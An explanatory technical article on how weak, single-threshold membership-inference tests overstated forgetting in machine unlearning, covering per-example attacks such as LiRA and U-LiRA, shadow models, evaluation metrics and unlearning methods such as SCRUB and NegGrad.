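# How weak membership-inference tests overstated forgetting in image and language model unlearning

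## What unlearning promises and how membership tests came to measure it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Methods that take little compute come with no proof that they worked, so researchers test them by experiment, usually with a membership-inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. A method passes if the attack can't pick out the deleted examples. Many methods for image classifiers passed, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that the usual attacks were too weak to show that the methods had worked. Those attacks applied one decision rule to every example. Attacks with a separate rule for each example found far more remaining influence from the deleted examples, both in image classifiers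 and in a language model.

### A deletion request

The original motive for unlearning came from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. A model trained on that data may have memorised some of it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as a game between an honest service provider and its users. When a user withdraws a record, the provider must delete it and replace any model trained on it with one that training without the record could plausibly have produced.

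Suppose a company has trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs, and the owners of 200 of them want their pictures out. The company can easily delete the files, but removing their influence from the network is hard. Every weight update after a photograph's first appearance depended on it to some degree, and there is no efficient way to compute how much one photograph contributed. The 200 photographs are the *forget set*, the other 24,800 are the *retain set*, and the existing network is the *original model*. The *retrained model* is what the company would get by starting again from fresh weights with only the retain set. It is the reference for successful unlearning because the 200 photographs played no part in producing it.

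*Exact unlearning* means producing a model that provably comes from the same process as the retrained one. The company can retrain in full, or it can organise training in advance so that retraining takes less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into shards, train one network per shard and combine the networks' predictions by majority vote, so a deletion request requires retraining on only one shard. On two simple datasets, this ran 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining and lost under two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, the speed-up was 1.36 times and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels) fell by 19.45 points, though starting from a pretrained network recovered most of that.

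*Approximate unlearning*, also called inexact unlearning, edits the original model. Typically the company runs extra training steps that raise the loss on the forget set, lower it on the retain set, or do both. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct label. Editing the model is much cheaper than starting over; Hayes and colleagues note estimates that training a model like GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. However, the company gets no formal guarantee.

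### Which model counts as a match

Training is random. The starting weights vary, and so does the order in which the examples arrive, so two honest retraining runs produce two different networks. There is no single retrained model to hit. The usual goal therefore concerns distributions: if one could run the whole procedure many times, the collection of unlearned models should look like the collection of retrained ones. Bourtoule and colleagues require the two distributions to be identical. A looser version borrows its form from differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one record can change a computation's output. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state it as follows. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full training data, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Then for every set $R$ of possible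 models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero the distributions coincide. As they grow, the unlearned models may drift further from the retrained ones.

For most approximate methods on deep networks, nobody can prove a useful $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so researchers have to estimate the gap. Comparing weights is an unreliable way to do this, whether the distance between them is large or small. A large distance may mean nothing, because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, reordering a network's internal units can change its weights a lot without changing any output, and retraining with a new random seed changes them too.

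Closeness in weights to a model trained without the record doesn't prove unlearning either. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that a training step uses the average gradient over a small batch, and that quite different batches can have almost the same average. A provider could go back through the training log and replace each batch that contained the withdrawn record with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same step. The altered log would then describe a training run that never used the record yet ended at the original weights. By the standard of closeness in weights, the provider would have unlearned the record without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that an auditor should check the procedure. A test on a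 finished model, such as a membership test, can therefore expose a failed removal, but passing it doesn't show how the weights were produced.

Accuracy on the forget set is even easier to compute, but a properly unlearned classifier can still label many of the 200 photographs correctly. The retrained model does, because it has seen plenty of other cats. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that unlearning has to remove only the *additional* knowledge that came from training on those particular pictures. They quantify this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model labels an example correctly when the example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is left out. The score is near zero for a photograph of an ordinary cat, so deleting the photograph should barely change the model's answer. The score is high for a cat that someone has mislabelled "chair",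 because only a model that trained on that picture would call it a chair.

Checking whether forget-set accuracy *equals* the retrained model's is therefore better, but still too coarse. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, compared two approximate methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The two methods' forget-set accuracies differed from the retrained model's by almost the same amount, 7.5 and 7.75 points. The researchers then ran a membership-inference attack on the most strongly memorised of the deleted examples, allowing false alarms on 1% of never-seen examples. The attack identified 8.53% of the deleted examples after the first method and 22.75% after the second.

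### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote membership inference down as a game, and later work mostly keeps their form:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh one from the same population.
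3. The attacker receives the example with its correct label, and may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so the attacker can't infer the result of the coin flip from the example alone. Any success rate above 50% has to come from information in the model. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the example is below some cutoff, because training lowers the loss on training examples.

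For unlearning, Hayes and colleagues add a step. After training, the challenger chooses a forget set and runs the unlearning algorithm. Heads now means an example from the forget set, tails still means an example the model never saw, and the attacker queries the unlearned model. The attacker also knows which training and unlearning algorithms the challenger used. Researchers call an attack for this game a U-MIA, an unlearning membership test. If unlearned and retrained models had the same distribution, even the best possible attacker could do no better than guess, so the game can serve as a proxy for matching distributions, which nobody can check directly.

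An ordinary membership attack separates examples a model was trained on from examples it was never trained on, mainly by looking for unusually low loss. The unlearning game requires separating examples that were trained on and then unlearned from examples never trained on, and an unlearned example may not have a low loss. Several of the evaluations that Hayes and colleagues survey nonetheless trained a classifier to tell retained examples from test examples and then ran it on the forget set. One of them measured success by how many forget-set examples the classifier labelled as non-members. If an unlearning method drove the loss on all 200 photographs extremely high, the classifier would label every one a non-member and the method would get a perfect score, but an attacker who had observed the method at work would immediately pick out the same photographs. U-LiRA, the per-example test of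 Hayes and colleagues, therefore learns what unlearned examples look like from models that the evaluator has trained and then applied unlearning to.

### Over-unlearning

Over-unlearning means driving the loss on forgotten data too high, which can also compromise privacy. Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.02 on one photograph, and models that never saw it have losses between 0.5 and 1.1. If unlearning stops at 0.1, the loss is still low enough to suggest that the model was trained on the photograph. If unlearning continues until the loss reaches 6, that is far above the range for models that never saw the photograph, and an attacker can tell that somebody deleted it. The loss should therefore be as high as the retrained model's and no higher. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) states the same privacy goal using error instead of loss.

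Hayes and colleagues tried to remove random strings from a language model. The unlearning had worked by the second pass, but from the third pass on the strings became easier to identify again. By the tenth, the membership-inference attack did as well as it had before unlearning began.

A model retrained without the forget set would show when to stop unlearning, but having one would make unlearning unnecessary. Kurmanji and colleagues instead use the model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set is all one class, these are held-out images of that class. This is a sensible reference for the forget set as a whole, but it may be quite inaccurate for a single photograph, because a blurry or mislabelled picture should have a much higher loss than a typical one.

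### Scoring an attack

An attack usually gives each example a score and flags it as unlearned if the score is above a cutoff the evaluator picks. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned examples the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of never-seen examples it flags. The table has invented counts for two attacks, each run on 1,000 unlearned and 1,000 never-seen examples.

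| Attack and cutoff | Unlearned examples flagged | Never-seen examples flagged | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, loose cutoff | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| A, strict cutoff | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| B, strict cutoff | 210 | 10 | 60% |

*Attack accuracy* is the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%. Attack B scores (210 + 990) / 2,000, or 60%, and attack A also scores 60% at its loose cutoff. Yeom and colleagues report a rescaled version called the advantage, which is twice the accuracy minus one, or equivalently TPR minus FPR. Both attacks have an advantage of 0.2 here.

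The *AUC*, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all cutoffs. It is the chance that a random unlearned example scores higher than a random never-seen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Joining each attack's points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.60 for both A and B, so this measure can't separate them either, but *TPR at 1% FPR* can. With ten false alarms allowed, A finds 1% of the unlearned examples, no better than chance, while B finds 21%. The owners of the 210 photographs B finds have a real complaint, but A's results give owners little basis for one.

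In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran the simple loss attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, without any unlearning. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the evidence of membership should have been strongest, it was right 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from images with very high loss, which it reliably identified as unseen.

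TPR at a low FPR has its own weakness, because it ignores how rare the targets are. In the table, 210 of B's 220 flags are correct. If only one queried photograph in a hundred were an unlearned one, the same rates would give 990 false flags for every 210 true ones, and B's flags would be right about one time in six. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports this kind of drop for a strong per-example attack on models that generalise well. The measure is still usable for comparing unlearning methods, but it can mislead anyone who reads it as the risk to a particular person.

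### What the deletion is for

People ask for unlearning with at least three aims in mind, and a method can meet one and miss another. Two of these aims are to hide that a record was ever in the training data and to match a model retrained without it. A perfect match would hide the record, but a method can hide the record without producing a match. Naderloui and colleagues set up a separate game for each aim. In their privacy game, the attacker sees only the unlearned model and has to tell deleted records from never-seen ones. In their matching game, the attacker sees an output and has to say whether it came from the unlearned model or from one trained without the record. If an unlearning method distorts the model's outputs on deleted and never-seen records alike, the attacker has little to go on in the privacy game but can use the distortion to recognize the unlearned model in the matching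 game. They found a case close to this with a method that prunes small weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Attack accuracy was 54.4% in the privacy game and 81.1% in the matching game.

The third aim is to remove a capability or a behaviour, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. For this aim, a model retrained without the forget set may be the wrong target to match. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who has trained a model on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If a model retrained on everything else could still solve such problems, then fully removing the influence of those solutions would leave the skill in place. Triantafillou and colleagues propose comparing against a model that never trained on *any* example of the behaviour, but concede that in practice nobody may be able to list all those examples. Many methods don't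 attempt to remove either the data's influence or the capability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think (2024)* separates methods that remove the influence of data from methods that suppress outputs, and training a model to refuse a question belongs in the second group.

Researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for deleting a specified set of training data. Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they call that "untraining" and want to keep "unlearning" for removing the behaviour. What counts as success also depends on the aim. For a classifier with harmful biases, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error on the forget set, which in a privacy case would be over-unlearning. WMDP is a benchmark that scores unlearning in language models by how far their accuracy falls on questions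 about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Yoon and colleagues observe that its unlearning request does not correspond to a well-defined set of training data. A membership test therefore has no deleted records to look for.

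## Why a failed attack proves little, and what a per-example attack adds

Suppose an evaluator plays the membership game against an unlearned classifier, and the attack guesses right 52% of the time. Either the unlearning worked or the attack was poor, and the evaluator can't tell which from this score. A score of 80% would be much clearer evidence that the unlearning had failed. Hayes and colleagues base their criticism on this asymmetry. If an attack is far from the best possible one, its failure is very weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

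### The limit on any attack

Take one photograph. Let $P$ be the distribution of what the attacker might observe if the model trained on the photograph and then unlearned it, and let $Q$ be the distribution if the model never saw it. An attack amounts to choosing a set $F$ of observations to flag as "unlearned". Because the coin in the game is fair, the attack's accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 P(F) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - Q(F)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(P(F) - Q(F)\bigr).$$

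The largest value of $P(F) - Q(F)$ over all $F$ is the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions. It is zero if they are identical and one if they never overlap. The best possible attack is therefore right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) gives the same limit in terms of the attacker's advantage, which can't exceed the TV, and adds that there is no clear way to calculate the TV in general.

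Any one attack therefore gives a lower bound on the distance. An attack with 60% accuracy shows that the distance is at least 0.2. An attack with 50% accuracy shows only that it is at least zero, which is true of any distance. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) defines unlearning quality in terms of the largest advantage that *any* efficient attacker could reach, so running one attacker can show that the quality is low but not that it is high.

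A successful attack still needs checking. A test on 200 unlearned and 200 never-seen photographs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 52% could easily be luck. The forget set might also contain easier photographs than the comparison set, and an attack could then separate the two even on a properly retrained model. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework* swaps the two sets and averages the results, so that a bias towards certain photographs cancels out.

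In the game, the attacker gets the photograph as well as the model, so the limit applies to each photograph separately. Average accuracy can reach $(1 + \text{the average distance})/2$. An attack that uses only a score, and ignores which photograph the score came from, has to separate two pooled distributions. The distance between the pooled distributions is at most the average of the separate distances, and it may be far smaller.

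### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, every photograph has a score, such as the model's confidence in the right label on some suitable scale. Each photograph has its own average score across models that never trained on it, high for an ordinary picture of a cat and low for a blurry one. These averages are normally distributed across photographs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Retraining with a new random seed varies a photograph's score around its average with standard deviation 1. Unlearning is incomplete and leaves every score 2 higher than complete unlearning would.

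An attacker with one shared threshold sees both kinds of variation at once. Variances add, so the never-seen scores have variance $25 + 1 = 26$ and standard deviation 5.10. The unlearned scores have the same spread around a mean of 2. The best threshold is halfway between the means, at 1. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean, the accuracy is

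$$\Phi(1/5.10) = \Phi(0.196) \approx 0.58.$$

A per-example attacker knows each photograph's own average. For a photograph with an average of 7, models that never saw it give scores around 7 and unlearned models give scores around 9, both with standard deviation 1. The best threshold is 8, one standard deviation from each mean, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. The same calculation works for every other photograph with a different threshold. The models are the same as before, but this attacker doesn't mistake an easy photograph for an incompletely unlearned one.

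The shared threshold does even worse if unlearning overshoots on some photographs. Let half the scores move up by 2 and half move down by 2, independently of the photographs' averages. The mean unlearned score is then exactly the mean never-seen score. The best the attacker can do with one threshold is to put it far out in a tail, for example at 5.1, and flag everything above it. This catches 17.7% of the unlearned photographs and wrongly flags 15.9% of the never-seen ones, so the accuracy is

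$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.177 - 0.159) \approx 0.51.$$

Flagging both tails raises this to only 52%. The per-example attacker sets the threshold 1 above a photograph's average if unlearning raises that photograph's value, and 1 below if unlearning lowers it. This attacker is still right 84% of the time.

This mixture of shifts is roughly what to expect from a method that stops when the forget set *as a whole* looks like held-out data. Hayes and colleagues observe that examples are unlearned at different rates, so at any single stopping point some may have been unlearned too much and others too little.

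The per-example attacker gains more when the photographs differ more. If the averages had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the shared threshold in the first case would be right 76% of the time. If all the averages were equal, both attackers would be right 84% of the time. Real photographs differ a lot. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses on individual images, separating the networks that had trained on an image from those that hadn't. Some images had a low loss even in networks that hadn't trained on them, and others had a fairly high loss even in networks that had. This is why the simple loss attack could reliably identify only non-members.

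### The likelihood ratio

A per-example attacker still has to decide which scores to flag. If the attacker knows both distributions, the best rule follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. For a given false-positive rate, no test catches more true cases than one that flags the scores with the highest *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the score if the model unlearned the photograph, divided by its probability if the model never saw it.

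One can think of false positives as a budget. The table has invented figures for a single photograph.

| Loss on the photograph | Share of never-seen models | Share of unlearned models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Middle | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| High | 5% | 30% | 6 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, flagging high losses catches 30% of the unlearned cases, while flagging low losses catches only 10%. An attacker who made the usual assumption that members have low loss would therefore have chosen the weaker test. An attacker who can accept a 10% false-positive rate should flag both high and low losses.

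Ideally the attacker would compute the ratio for the whole model, dividing the probability of getting exactly these weights under one of the two histories by the probability under the other, but nobody can do this for a deep network. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, instead computes the ratio for one number, the model's confidence in the example's correct label. The lemma guarantees that this is the best test based on that number, provided the attacker has the number's distribution right under each history, but the guarantee doesn't cover evidence elsewhere in the model.

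To estimate the distributions, the attacker trains *shadow models*, which are models like the target but with known training sets. Each trains on a random subset of the data, chosen so that every example is in half of the subsets. The attacker can therefore use the same shadow models to attack every example. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their experiments.

The raw confidence $p$ is awkward to model, because well-fitted examples crowd up against 1. The attack rescales it to

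$$\phi(p) = \log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Rescaling turns confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so small differences near 1 become large. Carlini and colleagues found that the rescaled values roughly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, unlike the raw confidence or the loss. For each example, the attacker then needs only four numbers: the mean and variance of the rescaled confidence among shadow models that trained on it, and the same two among shadow models that didn't. The attacker queries the target model, finds the height of each fitted curve at the observed value, and divides one height by the other.

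Suppose an example's fitted means are 3 for models not trained on it and 5 for models trained on it, both with standard deviation 1, and the target model's value is 4.5. The likelihood ratio is $e^{-0.125}/e^{-1.125} = e \approx 2.7$, which favours membership. For another example, with means of 7 and 9 and the same standard deviations, a value of 4.5 gives a ratio of about 0.0009, which is strong evidence against membership.

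Carlini and colleagues measured what each ingredient contributed on CIFAR-10, in ordinary membership inference without any unlearning.

| Attack | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 0.0% |
| One threshold, with rescaling and several queries | 0.1% |
| Separate threshold for each example | 1.7% |
| Separate thresholds, with rescaling | 1.9% |
| The same, with fitted Gaussians | 5.6% |
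| The same, with queries on mirrored and shifted copies | 8.4% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so rescaling and extra queries did not help until the attack treated each example separately. Using a different threshold for each class improved neither accuracy nor the share of members found at low false-positive rates. Overall accuracy rose much less, from 59.4% for the loss attack to 63.8% for LiRA. The gap in the worked example is therefore larger than readers should usually expect, and most of the practical gain was in identifying members confidently.

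Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, also conclude that fitting the threshold to each example makes membership inference much stronger. They show that an average can greatly understate how detectable an individual example is. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attack could detect one example 99.9% of the time while the average over the population was 4%, a result cited by Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*.

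### From LiRA to U-LiRA

U-LiRA adapts this attack to unlearning. To test one example $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ its label, the evaluator needs the training algorithm $A$, the unlearning algorithm $U$ and the finished model under test. The procedure of Hayes and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Draw a dataset $D$ that includes $z$.
2. Train a model on $D$.
3. Apply $U$ to that model to unlearn $z$.
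4. Train another model from scratch on $D$ without $z$.
5. Record the rescaled confidence that the unlearned model gives to label $y$, and separately record the retrained model's.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are $T$ values of each kind.
7. Fit one Gaussian to the unlearned values and another to the retrained values.
8. Query the model under test on $x$ and rescale its confidence to get $o$.
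9. Divide the height of the unlearned curve at $o$ by the sum of both curves' heights there. If the result is above one half, guess that the model trained on $z$ and then unlearned it.

If both histories were equally likely to begin with, dividing the likelihood of one by the sum of the two gives the probability of that history. A likelihood ratio of 2.7 becomes $2.7/3.7$, or 73%. The right threshold for maximizing accuracy is one half, which corresponds to a ratio of one.

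U-LiRA changes only one of LiRA's two distributions. LiRA builds its "member" distribution from models $A(D \cup \{z\})$, which were trained on the example $z$ and still carry its full influence. U-LiRA applies unlearning to these models first and uses the resulting models, $U(A(D \cup \{z\}), z)$. Both attacks build the "non-member" distribution from models trained without the example, $A(D \setminus \{z\})$.

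The replacement matters most when a method over-unlearns. Suppose an example scores around 9 in models that trained on it, 5 in models that never saw it and 2 after unlearning, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. Ordinary LiRA would put its threshold at 7 and classify a score of 2 as a clear non-member. U-LiRA would put its threshold at 3.5 and classify any lower score as unlearned. Carlini and colleagues also describe a version of LiRA that needs less computation because it trains only the models without the example and flags unusually high confidence. It would also miss the over-unlearned example.

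The procedure as written unlearns one example at a time, but some unlearning methods perform much worse on very small forget sets. In their image experiments, Hayes and colleagues therefore unlearned 200 photographs at a time. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's training set and applied unlearning to each network with 40 different forget sets. This produced 10,240 unlearned models, half used as shadow models and half as targets. For each photograph, they used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. The second group had unlearned other photographs, so they were not strictly retrained models. On these classifiers, U-LiRA was more accurate than the strongest shared-rule attack against every unlearning method they tried.

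### When the Gaussian fit fails

The attack assumes that scores follow the shape of the fitted curves, and unlearning can break that assumption. Suppose an example's scores in never-seen models have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and unlearning leaves the score very close to 3 in half of the models and very close to 5 in the other half. The unlearned scores also have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so the fitted curves coincide, every ratio is one, and the attack does no better than chance. It misses a real difference, since a score near 4 would be common in never-seen models and almost impossible after unlearning.

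Hayes and colleagues constructed a toy case of this kind, in which the unlearned distribution had two humps but nearly the same mean and variance as the never-seen one. U-LiRA with Gaussians was correct about 58% of the time. They then replaced the Gaussians with a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump on each observed value and adds the bumps up, so the curve can take any shape. Accuracy rose to nearly 80%. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the scores of one unlearned image were skewed with a long tail. The Gaussian version reached 50.1% accuracy on that image, and the kernel version reached 55.6%.

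The CIFAR-10 case shows that a per-example attack can perform at chance level because of a flaw in the attack itself. The case is a single image, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Hayes and colleagues add that it would be easy to give any model two-humped outputs without retraining it. A provider who knew that an auditor would use Gaussian U-LiRA could exploit this.

Dropping the Gaussian assumption everywhere would make low false-positive rates harder to test, though, because a test that relies only on observed values has little information about rare ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that one such attack can't be set to a false-positive rate below $1/N$ with $N$ shadow models, so 256 models are too few for a rate of 0.1%. Assuming a Gaussian provides estimates for the rare values too, so when it fits, the attack needs far fewer models. Their Gaussian attack matched an earlier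 one that didn't make the assumption, with 400 times fewer models.

### How many shadow models, and trained on what

Fitting a mean and a variance to each example takes a fair number of shadow models. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA's performance fell quickly with fewer than 64 models in total and improved little with more. With few models, LiRA worked better when it used a separate mean for each example but one variance for all of them. With 1,024 models, separate variances were slightly better, and the attack identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 7.9% using a shared variance.

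For their language model, Hayes and colleagues could train only ten shadow models of each kind. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about 24%, compared with about 6% from 128. Because they tested on separate target models, such errors should mostly weaken the attack, making it understate the remaining influence.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Jälkö and colleagues point out that shadow models usually train on overlapping subsets of one fixed dataset, so their scores vary less than they would if every model had fresh data. If each subset contains a fraction $r$ of the dataset, the variance due to the choice of data is multiplied by about $1 - r$. Hayes and colleagues used random halves, which cut this variance by about half.

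If all of the noise in the first case of the worked example came from the choice of training data, its standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.71, and per-example accuracy would rise from 84% to 92%. The shared threshold's accuracy would stay at 58%, because differences between photographs account for most of the spread. So this bias can make the advantage of a per-example attack look bigger than it would be on fresh data. The real effect is smaller than in this calculation, because noise from random seeds and batch order doesn't shrink.

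Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the bias in ordinary membership inference, on a tabular dataset and on pathology images. The larger the fraction of the pool that each model used, the more the measured AUC exceeded a reference value from a much larger population. Dividing the variances by $1 - r$ removed most of the excess on the images but overcorrected on the tabular data, where a version that estimated the training noise separately stayed closer to the reference. They did not test unlearned models, but U-LiRA's sampling has the same structure. Its accuracy is a fair lower bound for the setting Hayes and colleagues tested, with random halves of CIFAR-10, but may be somewhat high for models trained on fresh photographs.

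Pooling causes a subtler problem. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate separately for each example takes many models, so evaluators often pool the LiRA scores of all examples and choose one threshold on the ratio. Jälkö and colleagues show that the resulting 1% is only an average, and that the rate for individual examples can vary widely around it. In their experiments, the pooled detection rate was higher than the average rate when every example is held to 1%. This is expected from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, since a common threshold on the ratio allows more false positives on the examples where they yield the most detections. The remedy is to measure each score in standard deviations from that example's never-seen mean before pooling. U-LiRA's plain accuracy doesn't require choosing a pooled threshold, because its threshold is fixed at one half.

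### Does any attacker know this much?

U-LiRA assumes that the attacker knows how the provider trained the model and unlearned the data, and can sample similar data. An outsider querying a commercial classifier can't be sure of having this knowledge or data.

Some of the assumptions matter little. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34, a common image network, using shadow models of a smaller or larger design, the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%. The choice of optimizer made little difference, and so did using shadow data that didn't overlap with the target's training set. A wrong guess about the data augmentation (the random shifts and flips applied to images during training) weakened the attack most, and shadow data from a different source also weakened it.

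These experiments didn't involve unlearning, where a wrong guess could do more damage. As Hayes and colleagues unlearned random strings from their language model, the scores for those strings moved from one side of the scores for never-seen strings to the other. An attacker who guessed the wrong number of passes could therefore set a threshold that flags the wrong side.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* makes the strongest case that such attacks exaggerate the danger. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate when the target model was trained with the usual recipe from the attack literature. It found 2.7% when training included stronger measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when training also started from a pretrained network. Even these figures assume that the attacker can set thresholds using the target model's own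 labelled data. When the attacker had to take thresholds from shadow models instead, the false-positive rate became hard to control. On the networks with stronger measures against overfitting, an intended rate of 0.001% averaged 0.033% in practice.

This criticism applies to the image experiments of Hayes and colleagues, who trained without data augmentation to match earlier unlearning work. Their networks reached only 73% test accuracy, and better-trained classifiers would probably leak less. But under all three training recipes in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack*, a shared threshold found about 0.1% of members, which is no better than chance. Even under the recipe least favourable to it, LiRA detected some leakage that the shared threshold missed.

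Hayes and colleagues accept that the access they assume may be unrealistic in most settings. But they say papers on approximate unlearning rarely define a *threat model*, a statement of which attackers a method should withstand and what those attackers know. Without one, they argue, the evaluator should assume a strong attacker, because privacy is generally a worst-case property and testing against a weak attacker gives false reassurance.

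The reply is convincing when the aim is to test whether the unlearned model resembles a retrained one, as it usually is in unlearning papers. The person running that test is normally the developer or an auditor, who has the training code, the unlearning code and the data, and has no reason to ignore them. The weaker tests also relied on information that no outsider would have. The shared-rule attack that Hayes and colleagues used as their baseline is trained on the target model's outputs for half of the forget set, with labels showing which examples the provider deleted.

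The reply is less convincing as a guide to the risk a particular person faces from a particular outsider. A provider worried only about anonymous users with a limited number of queries could reasonably use a weaker test, but would have to specify that attacker in advance. Hayes and colleagues ask researchers to do this in future unlearning papers.

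## The population-level results that favoured approximate unlearning on image classifiers

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers proposed unlearning methods for image classifiers that needed less computation than retraining, and tested many of them with membership-inference attacks that apply the same rule to every image. The best methods scored close to retraining on these tests. Two of the most successful were SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, from *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023).

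### How the methods change a trained network

*Fine-tuning* is the simplest method. The developer continues training the original model on the retain set alone, hoping that it will lose its fit to the removed photographs. Networks lose old abilities when their training data changes, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, but here the data hardly changes. If the network already fits the retain set perfectly, the loss is near zero, so further training barely changes the weights.

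*NegGrad* trains only on the forget set, with the gradient reversed so that each step raises the loss. It is fast, but nothing in the method preserves accuracy on the retained data. When Jia and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, it took 0.31 minutes, compared with 42.15 for retraining. Its accuracy on the retained photographs was 93.31%, compared with 100% for the retrained model.

Kurmanji and colleagues combined the two in *NegGrad+*, which minimises

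$$\beta\,\bar L_r(w) - (1-\beta)\,\bar L_f(w),$$

where $\bar L_r$ and $\bar L_f$ are the average losses on the retain and forget sets for a network with weights $w$. On full CIFAR-10 they set $\beta$ to 0.9999, and they warn that small values quickly make training blow up. This is unsurprising, since the loss has no upper limit and the second term can keep falling forever.

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two methods that change only a network's last $k$ layers. *CF-k* fine-tunes those layers on the retain set, and *EU-k* resets and retrains them. EU stands for "exact unlearning", but the method is exact only if the earlier layers hold no information about the forget set, and they were trained on it too. Kurmanji and colleagues froze everything except the network's last block in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

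*ℓ1-sparse unlearning* is fine-tuning with a penalty. It minimises $\bar L_r(w) + \lambda\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero even when the retain loss is already tiny, so it moves the network where plain fine-tuning may not. Jia and colleagues support sparsity mainly with experiments. They also give a bound on the distance in weights between a model unlearned by gradient ascent and a retrained one. This bound shrinks as more weights are set to zero, but it is weak support because closeness in weights is a poor indicator of unlearning.

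*SCRUB* starts with a copy of the original network and changes it selectively. Let $d(x;w)$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities that the original network gives for image $x$ and those that the changed network gives. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. SCRUB minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r} d(x;w) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} \ell(x,y;w) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f} d(x;w).$$

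Here $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the retain and forget sets, $N_r$ and $N_f$ are their sizes, $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable constants. The first two terms keep the network accurate and close to the original on the retain set, and the last term drives it away from the original on the forget set.

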